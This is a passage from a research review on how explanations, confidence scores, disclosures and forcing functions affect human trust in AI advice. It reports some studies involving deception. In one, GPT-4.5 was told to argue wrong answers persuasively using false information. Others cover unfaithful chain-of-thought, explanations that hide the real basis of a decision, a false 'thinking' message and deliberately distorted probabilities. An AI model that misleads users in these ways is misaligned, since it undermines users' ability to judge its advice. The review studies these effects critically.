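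The correlations do not show which came first. Distrust may lead people to check the documents, as one participant suggested: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Reading the documents may also reveal errors and so reduce trust. Either way, the AI was wrong half the time and did not deserve much trust, so the greater trust among people who used the explanations does not show that the explanations worked well.

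### The case against explanations as a means of calibration

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, reject the assumption that explanations added to complex models after the fact can calibrate trust. Their criticism does not extend to models simple enough to understand directly. Drawing on an earlier experiment, they argue that people take explanations as "a general signal of competence" instead of judging each one by its content. If so, explanations would increase acceptance of both right and wrong advice.

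In a study of brain imaging, GPT-4 rarely signalled uncertainty, and its detailed, fluent explanations led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. In another study, people trusted "placebo" explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones. But fluency alone cannot determine whether people accept wrong advice, because a language model's explanations of law questions helped people correct errors, and those explanations were presumably fluent too.

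Afroogh and colleagues also cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that explanations did not protect the clinicians, but it does not show that they lowered accuracy further, since biased advice can mislead people on its own.

Many explanation tools use a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation is perfect, it could replace the original, and nobody would need an explanation. Otherwise, users need a further explanation of how the two models differ, and so on without end. But this regress stops once users can check the explanation against something else. For example, a person who sees that the path to a suggested exit goes through a wall knows the suggestion is wrong, without needing to know how the AI drew the path.

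There is considerable evidence, including from Bansal and colleagues' experiments, that the criticism often holds. But it is too strong if it means that explanations can't help people reject wrong advice. Explanations reduced acceptance of wrong exits in large mazes, and RoboLeader's reasons reduced acceptance of wrong detours in the first convoy experiment. On the law questions, people who had a language model's explanations were more accurate than the AI itself.

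An explanation that improves decisions is useful even if a questionnaire shows no change in trust, because better decisions are the reason for wanting calibrated trust. This answers an objection that a defender of the criticism could raise, which is that these results concern reliance rather than trust. On the law questions, trust ratings did not differ significantly between the forms of support.

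Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts test and certify AI systems than have users rely on explanations. A doctor could learn from certification how often a system is right about a certain kind of patient, but would still need a way to judge whether it is right about a particular patient. Afroogh and colleagues accept that users need help with this and recommend prompts that make users actively question the system's advice.

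### Explanations that do not report what produced the output

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how sensible an explanation seems to people, and from utility, which is whether it helps them achieve their goal.

Suppose a hiring system gives an applicant a low score because of their postcode, but attributes the score to a short work history. The recruiter checks the CV, sees that the work history is short, and accepts the score. The explanation is plausible and cites a true fact, but it hides the real reason. A faithful explanation would have mentioned the postcode and exposed the fault.

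Afroogh and colleagues collect examples of tools whose explanations depend too little on the model to reveal much about what is wrong with it. One tool gave almost the same explanation for why a picture showed a husky as for why it showed a flute. Others produced similar-looking explanations even after researchers replaced the model's learned settings with random ones.

Even an explanation that passes a test of faithfulness can leave users unsure. In another imaging study, a tool highlighted the words that had supposedly led a model to choose a scanning protocol. When researchers removed those words, the model performed much worse, so they evidently mattered to it. But experts found that the highlighting often missed the details that should have decided the choice. The model might have ignored those details, or the tool might have failed to show that the model used them, so the experts had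 reason to doubt the explanation as well as the model.

Language models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Afroogh and colleagues cite research by Turpin and colleagues which found that this reasoning often fails to capture how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like a record of that process. They also cite a study of news claims in which 25% of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect reasons for a correct verdict. A user who checked those reasons might have rejected good advice.

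Researchers still have trouble measuring how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects its computation, because they cannot simply read the computation and compare the two. The 2026 thesis includes a framework for testing whether existing measures of faithfulness are reliable.

Users do not always need a faithful explanation. If an argument shows that an answer to a law question follows from the passage, the answer is right, whatever process produced it. The maze paths were not faithful to any AI's reasoning, since the AI was simulated, but people could still use them to find errors. Faithfulness matters most when users cannot verify the answer and have to judge the process instead. The recruiter cannot look up how well an applicant will do the job, so an explanation that omits the postcode removes the best chance of noticing that the score is unfair.

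## How trust changes after unexpected behaviour

A recruiter who discovers that an applicant's postcode decided a score will read the system's next score differently, even if that score is sound. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) divides how trust changes over time into phases. People form trust, lose some of it when the system does something unwelcome or unexpected, and may then regain it or settle at a new level. These phases can overlap and recur.

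### A robot that leaves the planned route

Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, tracked how trust changed when a robot behaved unexpectedly in a virtual military mission. Each of 82 participants, mostly students, followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. On the way they counted coloured barrels that might contain bombs. They had already seen the route in a video and followed it in a training mission that went to plan. In the second mission, the robot turned off towards a riverbed instead of heading for the bridge. Participants could not see why, because the river was out of sight at that point.

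The robot turned silently for half of the participants, while the other half heard a synthetic voice announce a faster route "because the river had dried up". The team then either crossed the riverbed and arrived two minutes early, or hit quicksand and missed the helicopter.

The mission paused at four points, and participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on a scale from 1 to 7. Strictly, these ratings measure how trustworthy they thought the robot was rather than trust itself. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages and differences.

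| | Everyone | Robot explained the turn | Robot turned in silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | 5.1 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Just after the turn | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Before the outcome | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| After the outcome | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

Trust in the robot fell by about a point after the silent turn and by almost nothing after the explained turn. The gap between the groups narrowed over the mission but remained significant. The last row combines successful and failed missions, although success raised trust and failure lowered it. Trust was 1.6 points higher after a success than after a failure, twice the remaining effect of the explanation.

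Kox and colleagues expected people who had already lost trust at the silent turn to react more strongly to a failure, but found no sign of this. The outcome affected trust by about the same amount whether or not the robot had explained itself, and a success restored much of the trust lost at the silent turn. With only about 20 people in each combination of explanation and outcome, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

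### Protecting trust or calibrating it

Participants heard the same explanation whether or not the riverbed would turn out to be passable, and they had no information that could distinguish the two cases. Just before the outcome, those whose mission was about to fail trusted the robot about as much as those whose mission was about to succeed. The explanation therefore protected trust in good and bad plans equally. To help participants calibrate their trust, the robot would have had to disclose something that differed between the two cases, such as whether it had tested the ground.

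Protecting trust can still be appropriate when robots that leave a route for a stated reason are usually right, because people who hear no reason will trust them too little. But in this experiment the detour failed for half the participants. It could save two minutes but risked the whole mission, and the bridge had worked in training. At those odds the detour was a poor gamble, and the participants who lost trust when the robot turned judged it more accurately, although they could not have known the odds.

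People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when luck played a large part, so their reaction to the outcome may not be justified. If a planner estimates a 55% chance of landing at the first attempt and the aircraft has to go around, that one result is very weak evidence that the estimate was wrong.

The experiment did not measure reliance, because participants had to stay close to the robot wherever it went. The robot that explained its turn had also given spoken updates throughout, so its voice might have increased trust in it. Kox and colleagues think this unlikely, since the voice made no difference during training, when everything went as expected.

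### Justifying an action and showing how it came about

Some explanations limit the loss of trust better than others. In *Explanations and trust* (2023), Lyons and colleagues had 148 people watch videos of a search-and-rescue robot that first followed its planned path and later departed from it. The robot and its human partner held a debriefing after each search, and the researchers compared four versions of the second debriefing. Trust fell after the robot left its path, but it fell least when the robot gave a reason that showed it was aware of its surroundings. Viewers also shifted responsibility from the human to the robot. Because they were watching a video and had nothing at stake, the results may not carry over to someone whose safety depends on the robot.

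In *Probabilistic Explanation Dialog Augmentation*, Nothdurft, Richter and Minker distinguish justification, which gives a reason that supports an action, from transparency, which shows how the system chose it. They use "transparency" more narrowly than is usual in this field. A flight planner could justify an airport by pointing out that there is a hospital nearby. That may be a good reason to land there, but it would not explain how NASA's planner chose the airport, because that planner does not take hospitals into account. A transparent explanation would state that the planner had compared the risks of every runway within range and that this one had the lowest.

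Nothdurft and colleagues ran an online study in which a system worked smoothly for two rounds, then began to overrule its users, for example by changing the amount of food they had ordered. Users then received a justification, a transparent explanation or only a notice of the change.

| | No explanation | Justification | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in how understandable the system seemed (5-point scale) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
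| Fall in how reliable it seemed (5-point scale) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Users who quit during the last two rounds | 47% | 33% | 35% |

Both kinds of explanation seem to have helped, though the evidence for justifications is borderline. The differences between them are too small to rank them. Only 59 of the 139 people who started the study finished it, and the most annoyed participants had probably dropped out, so the true loss of trust without explanations may have been greater than measured.

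The difference between justifying an output and explaining how the system reached it matters for calibrating trust, whichever users prefer. A justification gives users grounds for accepting that output. Knowing how the system reached it also helps them predict the next output and when the method will fail.

A truthful explanation may also reveal that the system has different priorities from its user. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, a human or robot partner led participants into danger and then explained why. When the partner said it had failed to detect the threat, participants' ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered. When it said it had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk, only the ability rating recovered. The partial recovery after a deliberate choice is reasonable, because a partner that puts the mission ahead of safety will probably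 do so again. The full recovery after an error is harder to defend, because missing the threat showed a limit to the partner's ability.

### After a visible error

A plain mistake gives users direct evidence against a system, whereas an unexpected detour may turn out well. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose whether their rewards would depend on the future predictions of an algorithm or a human forecaster. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

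Some loss of confidence is rational. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard formula for how far feedback should move a person's estimate of an AI's accuracy:

new estimate = (S × p + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

A person's estimate of an AI's accuracy should depend on their initial estimate, the number of observations that estimate is worth, and the numbers of right and wrong answers seen since. Suppose a user expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, and this belief is worth ten observations. One error should lower the estimate to 73%, while one right answer should raise it only to 82%. An error should therefore change the estimate about four times as much as a right answer, so a stronger response to failure is not in itself a bias. If the belief is worth 100 observations, one error should lower the estimate only to 79%. The mistake that Dietvorst and colleagues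 identified was choosing a human over an algorithm that errs less.

In practice, people's stated beliefs often do not change. Biswas and colleagues analysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and who learned after each decision whether the AI had been right. In 67.3% of cases, their estimate of its accuracy stayed the same. On average, estimates moved about half as far as they should have under the formula, but the estimates that did change moved nearly the full amount. Some people may have ignored the feedback, while others may have changed their minds too little to bother moving a slider. A related paper, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), found that people carry their beliefs about an AI from one task to the next. A few grammar mistakes could therefore reduce people's trust in it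 as a travel planner, even though it may be much better or much worse at that task.

Explaining why a system makes errors can restore more trust than is warranted. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with an automated aid. Students who saw the aid make mistakes distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they knew why it might err. Knowing this increased their trust and reliance, even when neither was warranted.

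Suppose an aid that looks for soldiers in pictures mistakes shadows for them. A user who knows this can calibrate their trust by checking the pictures with shadows and relying on the aid for the rest. If the user merely finds the mistakes forgivable, they will accept more of them, because the aid still makes just as many.

### Advice that is wrong every time

People do not always stop relying on a system that makes mistakes, particularly if it can argue for its answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. They instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group.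 In one experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

Students clearly responded to the feedback. When the always-wrong assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth, while the always-right assistant's rate rose from 80% to 95%. Yet in the fifth conversation, about a question on which students had felt unsure, the assistant that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 61% of them, compared with about 40% who would have switched by chance given how unsure they were.

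The fifth answer was right for about half the students, so some of them gained by listening. But across the experiments without feedback, people did not learn to distrust the bad assistant, and it persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the good one. In another experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

These results are compatible with algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose between forecasters based on their records, whereas Jones and colleagues' participants also heard a fluent argument for each answer, which may have distracted them from the record. Students who received feedback could tell roughly how often the assistant had been wrong, but not whether it was mistaken or had been told to mislead them, and they rated the two explanations as about equally likely.

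### Early failures and lasting resistance

Trust may depend on the order of errors as well as their number. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) simulated the work of security analysts, who sort through alerts to find real attacks. An AI tool recommended a severity rating for each alert. Some participants relied on it more and decided faster as the session went on. Others saw misleading recommendations early and kept checking and overriding the tool even after it improved. Wary participants took cautious wording as confirmation of their doubts, while confident wording sometimes persuaded them for a while.

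The pattern is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for its cause. Malamas and Koutras give no sample size or statistical tests, and not all the participants were professional analysts. They also state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so early errors alone cannot explain why some people resisted and others did not. Those who resisted may have been the ones who noticed the errors, or may have been more cautious to begin with. Continued checking is also not necessarily a fault in a job where one missed attack can do serious damage.

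In one experiment that Fike and colleagues reviewed, higher stakes changed what people said about the AI more than how they behaved. None of the studies in the review formally tested whether users' reliance changed in line with a system's accuracy over time.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot on a construction task rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success and fell to 57.0 after a failure. When the robot apologised and displayed a sad face, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss, although neither the apology nor the face made the next delivery more likely to succeed. On a second task, the apology recovered 38% of the lost trust.

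*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring trust as failures accumulate. Breaking a promise to improve can do more damage than making no promise. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) adds that specific explanations of a failure have worked better than general acknowledgements. It is encouraging for trust calibration that words lose their effect when performance does not improve.

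### Explaining before or after the event

The robot in Kox and colleagues' experiment gave its reason as it turned, before anyone knew the result, while the one in Lyons and colleagues' experiment gave its reasons in a debriefing. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show which timing works better. Kox and colleagues cite a more direct comparison from automated driving, in which explanations strengthened trust more when given before an event than after it.

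Explaining an action beforehand has two advantages that a trust score may not capture. The user can still act on the explanation, for example by rejecting the detour, and can later check it against events. If the explanation is that the river has dried up, the user can see at the riverbank whether this is true and remember the result. An explanation given after a failure is harder to disprove, because the system or its designers can choose one that fits what happened. The drawback of explaining beforehand is that nobody knows which actions will surprise the user, and frequent explanations of ordinary behaviour take up attention. In the training mission, the robot's running commentary did not increase users' trust in it.

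If a system does not detect its own error, it may be possible to explain the error only afterwards. That explanation is most useful when it identifies the conditions under which the error will recur. Designers can also disclose known limits before anyone uses the system, so that fewer errors surprise users.

### Beyond a single session

Most of these experiments lasted one session, which may be too short for users to see how often a good system fails. If a system is right 95% of the time, a person who sees ten recommendations has a 60% chance of seeing no errors. Over 1,000 recommendations, the same person would see about 50. Researchers therefore make errors unusually frequent, or place one where everyone will see it, and measure the response within minutes. This can show that an error lowers trust, but not how long the effect lasts or whether people learn which cases to check.

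The first session is also unusual. Papagni, de Pagter and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial agents' explainability to support trust*, argue that trust is most at stake at the beginning, when users have no record to go on, and when the system behaves unexpectedly. An experiment that surprises newcomers combines both conditions. By the formula above, the same error should matter much less to someone with a year's experience, unless an update has changed the system and made that experience a poor guide.

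Longer studies are rare. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time although they recognised its imperfections. Dietvorst and colleagues saw abandonment instead, and some of the security participants showed lasting resistance. Professionals who use a tool every day can learn the consequences of its mistakes and how to work around them, but a student in a laboratory has little chance to do so.

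The same paper also warns that people who work with a capable AI for months might lose some of their own judgement, and that measures of trust and reliance would not reveal this loss. For example, a dispatcher who has accepted the planner's good recommendations for years may trust it exactly as much as it deserves, but still have become worse at noticing the rare occasions when it gets a runway wrong.

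## Explanations and displays designed to calibrate trust

A dispatcher who has accepted good advice from a system for years needs some sign when a recommendation is bad. A display can calibrate trust only if it looks different when the advice is wrong, and the user notices the difference and acts on it. Designers have tried adding confidence scores, warning users about known weaknesses, giving reasons for or against the advice, showing the evidence, and making users think before they see the answer. One problem with many of these designs is that the system that made the mistake also produces the sign that should reveal it.

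### What a confidence score means

Confidence scores are well calibrated if they match how often the system is right. About 80% of recommendations with a score of 80% should be correct. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that forecasts rain with 90% probability on many days, when it rains on only 70% of them. That model is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and the paper notes that modern neural networks are often overconfident too.

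Expected calibration error is a common summary of how closely a system's scores match its accuracy. Researchers group the recommendations by score, compare each group's average score with its accuracy, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a planner gives 100 recommendations a score of 90%, and 70 are right, and gives another 100 a score of 60%, and 60 are right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 10 points.

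A score can have a low calibration error without being useful. The planner in the earlier example was right 95% of the time in calm weather and 60% in storms, or 77.5% on average. If it displayed 77.5% beside every recommendation, its scores would be perfectly calibrated, but the dispatcher could not use them to tell which recommendations to check. Displaying 95% in calm weather and 60% in storms would be just as well calibrated and far more helpful. Even then, one in twenty of the recommendations scored at 95% would be wrong, and the dispatcher could not identify them from the score.

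### What users do with high and low scores

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles (50%), while people in a pilot study solved about 26%.

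Fregosi and colleagues used "calibrated" in an unusual, case-by-case sense. A label was calibrated if it showed high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one, and miscalibrated if it did the reverse. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated ones, and five had the middle label.

Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated labels. The table shows the two kinds of error separately. Each figure compares how often a bad outcome occurred with how often the corresponding good one did, and a value of 1 would mean they were equally common.

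| | Calibrated label | Miscalibrated label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice: right answers abandoned, compared with right answers kept | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Right advice: wrong answers kept, compared with wrong answers corrected | 0.54 | 6.29 |

People were more likely to accept wrong advice when the AI was highly confident, but low confidence did more harm. When the AI was right but only slightly confident, most people who had started with a wrong answer kept it.

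Participants had no way of knowing which labels to believe. Among the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label pointed the right way on eight, which is close to chance, but it still swayed people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people follow confidence labels, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer improved a real system's scores, because scores that are calibrated in the usual sense still accompany some wrong answers. With a calibrated score of 90%, one answer in ten is wrong, and users are especially likely to accept it. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result.

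Nizri and colleagues tested more directly whether better-calibrated scores change what people do. In one experiment, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity, saw a model's estimate of the chance of rain, and rated how likely they were to cancel. In the other, 175 people played loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve each loan, then saw a model's estimate of the chance of repayment and could revise their rating. Everyone saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

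Recalibration cut the rain model's calibration error from about 9 percentage points to less than 1, and the loan model's from about 6 to less than 1. But participants' ratings of their intentions followed the recalibrated scores about as closely as they had followed the originals. The original scores may already have been good enough, because participants used a five-point scale, on which 9 percentage points is less than half a step.

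A further adjustment had more effect. It came from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, according to which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The theory's standard formula for a stated probability p is

perceived probability = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.71, a value earlier researchers had estimated for Americans, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% like 17%. Nizri and colleagues applied the formula in reverse to the recalibrated scores, so that a true 80% would appear on screen as over 90%. In both experiments, people's actions then followed the model's predictions significantly more closely than with recalibration alone. Trust ratings were about the same for the original, recalibrated and adjusted scores.

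The researchers did not analyse right and wrong predictions separately, so the adjustment may have made people more responsive to both. The adjustment also makes the displayed number false. A dispatcher who kept records would find that landings with a displayed chance of over 90% succeeded only 80% of the time, and anyone who used the figure to weigh one risk against another would get the wrong answer. That might be tolerable in a weather app, but it is hard to defend in a tool for professionals who calculate with the numbers.

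The format of a score can matter too. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), 104 people answered customers' emails by choosing from eight prepared replies, which an AI had ranked. Half saw a decimal number beside each reply and half saw a traffic light. The AI's top-ranked reply was wrong for two of the ten emails, and in both cases its second-ranked reply was right.

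| Scores for first (wrong) and second (right) choice | Traffic lights | Correct with numbers | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

Markus and colleagues suggest that the colours misled people in the first case by marking the right reply red, and helped in the second by showing the two replies as equally likely. If so, the cut-off between yellow and red mattered more than the choice between numbers and colours. But one email of each type is very little evidence, and the researchers could not explain why the groups also differed on an email for which the AI's first choice was right.

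### Telling users about the limits beforehand

A designer can also explain a system's weaknesses before anyone uses it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a preregistered experiment whose hypotheses and plans they published in advance. In the experiment, 418 people in the UK assessed an AI's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. For each image, they saw a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a reliability score based on how familiar this kind of image was to the AI, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

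Participants read one of five introductions. One had no examples. Three showed examples of the AI's predictions, which were confident, unconfident or one of each. The fifth showed one of each and warned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

Ratings of trust in individual predictions differed reliably only between the groups given the fullest and the barest introductions. People who saw confident and unconfident examples and read a warning about the AI's limits gave average ratings of about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 for people who saw no examples. Frankness about weaknesses may have made the system seem more trustworthy, but the warning may not have caused the difference, because people who saw the examples without it did not differ significantly from either group.

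The researchers also calculated how far people's ratings were from six measures of the AI's performance. Disclosure made a significant difference to this distance on three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. But it mainly raised ratings, which brings them closer to a high benchmark and further from a low one. A general rise in trust does not necessarily help people tell good predictions from bad ones. Participants never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the experiment cannot show whether disclosure would have reduced overreliance.

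Ventura and colleagues had expected calibration to improve with experience, but found no sign of this over the 15 cases. This is only weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because participants saw the predictions without the true diagnoses and so had little to learn from.

The set of images participants saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the benchmarks, while the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But some of the 31% is probably an artefact of the measure. If everyone gave a rating of 70, participants who saw accurate predictions would be close to the benchmark and those who saw poor ones would be far from it. The set of images accounted for only 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

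A warning would probably be more useful if it described something users could recognise in the case in front of them. For example, telling users that a photograph is blurred and that the system often misreads blurred photographs gives them a reason to doubt that particular prediction, whereas telling them that small changes to a photograph can alter the result gives them a reason to doubt every prediction a little.

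### Reasons for and against

Explanations that support a recommendation can persuade people to accept it whether or not it is right. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to use this effect selectively. Their system gave reasons for its advice only when the user's trust was low. When trust was high, it gave a counter-explanation of why the advice might be wrong.

The participants were laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, and then made a final decision. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The system used this rating to decide what to show with the next problem.

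In a preliminary study without added explanations, doctors' trust was closely related to their next decision. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had GPT-4o write the explanations. Users whose trust was 4 or below saw three or four sentences supporting the advice. Those at 9 or 10 saw one or two reasons to doubt it, for instance that bronchitis was the most likely diagnosis but another illness was possible. The main outcome was "total inappropriate reliance", the rate of accepting wrong advice plus the rate of rejecting right advice, measured only in cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed. At low trust, supporting explanations reduced this total by 9% to 38%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was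 overconfident. At high trust, giving reasons for doubt reduced it by 19% to 36%.

A smaller test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, shows the two kinds of error separately. Each group of 30 people answered the science questions.

| | No added explanation | Explanation chosen according to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
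| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Showing the same kind of explanation every time worked less well. Doctors made less accurate decisions when they always saw supporting explanations than when they saw none. Always showing counter-explanations also did harm in one setting, where the AI was overconfident and users trusted it highly. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw supporting explanations stopped believing them after seeing too many misleading ones. They also suspect that people may read counter-explanations less closely when they appear every time.

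The main practical obstacle is finding out how much a user trusts the system. In the experiments, people simply reported it after every problem, but a busy doctor would not put up with that for long. The researchers tried to infer trust from the record instead. One method kept a running estimate, which it updated after each answer:

new estimate = r × outcome + (1 − r) × old estimate

The outcome is +1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r determines how quickly old results lose influence. For new participants, the estimates had a correlation of 0.43 with reported trust. The best of five methods reached 0.51. None was good at detecting unusually low or high trust, with no method scoring above 0.5 on a standard measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases and gives a perfect detector 1. All five also require information on whether the AI was right, which outside an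 experiment may take months to discover or never become clear.

Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. When the interface showed a supporting explanation, it made users wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test, a 10-second pause with no explanation reduced acceptance of wrong advice when users' trust was high. Showing a message for 10 seconds that the AI was "thinking" did not help users with low trust. The message was also false, because the AI was doing no further reasoning, and a display meant to calibrate trust should not mislead users.

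A deeper problem is that the system responds to the user's trust without considering whether that trust is justified. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be appropriate if the AI is much more accurate than the user. Low trust can be justified too. A doctor who has rightly become suspicious after several misdiagnoses by the AI will see only arguments in its favour the next time it is wrong. This may still improve average results across many cases, as it did in the experiments, but it is a strange way to treat someone whose suspicion is correct. The researchers suggest also considering the user's and the AI's confidence, and telling users that the system is tracking their trust.

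### Evidence that the user can check

An argument for or against a recommendation is more useful if it points to something the user can verify. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in a trivia tournament where 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI systems. On some questions, the human players agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before choosing a final answer.

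One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players said nitrogen. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the answer is element 7, nitrogen. The first system used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake. The wrong answer had the higher confidence score, but a quick look at the working was enough to find the right one, and the players kept their answer.

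The confidence scores were generally little help. When the systems' answers conflicted, teams that relied on the scores chose correctly only about half the time. Different people had built the systems, and a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

Gor and colleagues report that explanations citing specific clues from the question were more useful, increasing appropriate switching, in which a team abandons a wrong answer for a right one, by 12%. But the study did not assign explanations at random. Systems that cited clues may also have been better at answering, or may have cited them mostly on easier questions. The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause.

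The 12% also concerns only teams that began with a wrong answer. Citations could also make wrong advice more persuasive, and another of the study's results supports this concern. The researchers compared which features of an explanation predicted that an answer was correct and which predicted that people would choose it. Coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question were among the best signs of a correct answer, but people were more influenced by quotations and by words that resembled those in the question. Grounding in evidence was the only feature near the top of both lists. A reader who merely noticed a quotation, like the doctor impressed by a mark on a scan, could be misled by a wrong answer.

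Another approach is to show users the facts of the situation without the system's reasoning. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) used data from 180 people who worked with a recommender system on a trajectory-planning task. Some saw the kind of information about the task and its surroundings that the system used to make recommendations. Others saw a one-sentence explanation that cited two or three measures supporting the recommendation, and some saw both.

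The two kinds of help led to equal agreement on final decisions, but people who saw the context were less inclined to over-rely on the system and better at identifying the conditions in which it made mistakes. Both kinds increased participants' confidence in their own decisions and raised mental demand by about the same amount. A related study, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, also found that contextual information reduced overreliance and helped people recognise the system's limits.

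This result is consistent with the idea that context gives users an independent basis for judgement. An explanation starts from the recommendation and justifies it, so the user has to work backwards. With context, the user can form a view of the situation and compare the recommendation with it. However, the comparison in the 2024 study was not fully randomised. Srivastava and Feigh reused data from their earlier experiments for the context group and the group with no help, and recruited new participants for the explanations. Differences between the earlier and new participants could explain some of the result.

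Context does not help users spot a bad recommendation if they see the same outdated wind report that the system used, because the recommendation will look sensible.

### Making people think first

Evidence helps only if people look at it. Cognitive forcing functions interrupt quick decisions to make users think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested making people wait for the AI's suggestion, letting them choose whether to see it, and making them decide before seeing it. According to later researchers, making people decide first reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people also reported less trust in the system. Markus and colleagues add that forcing functions took more mental effort and that participants did not find them pleasant.

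Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, obtained the opposite result. They recruited 300 people to play staff in a university support office, and 298 finished. Participants saw the grades and background of 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also made a prediction for each student and was right about 11 of the 15. Half the participants saw its prediction immediately, and half had to make their own first. Within each group, about half also saw which three facts best supported the AI's prediction.

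Deciding before seeing the AI's prediction increased overreliance. The odds that a participant's final decision would match a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high as when the prediction appeared at once. Explanations made no significant difference to this. People who decided first were right 67% of the time before seeing the prediction. Final accuracy across the study was 73%, the same as the AI's.

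Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a decision were more open to the AI's advice afterwards. Or some participants may have made the same mistake as the AI, taken the matching answer as confirmation and stopped looking. In the trivia tournament, where teams also answered first, they kept a wrong answer 64.5% of the time when one AI gave the same answer and the other gave the right one. Spillner and colleagues' measure of overreliance included shared errors, so the increase need not mean that the AI led more people to abandon right answers.

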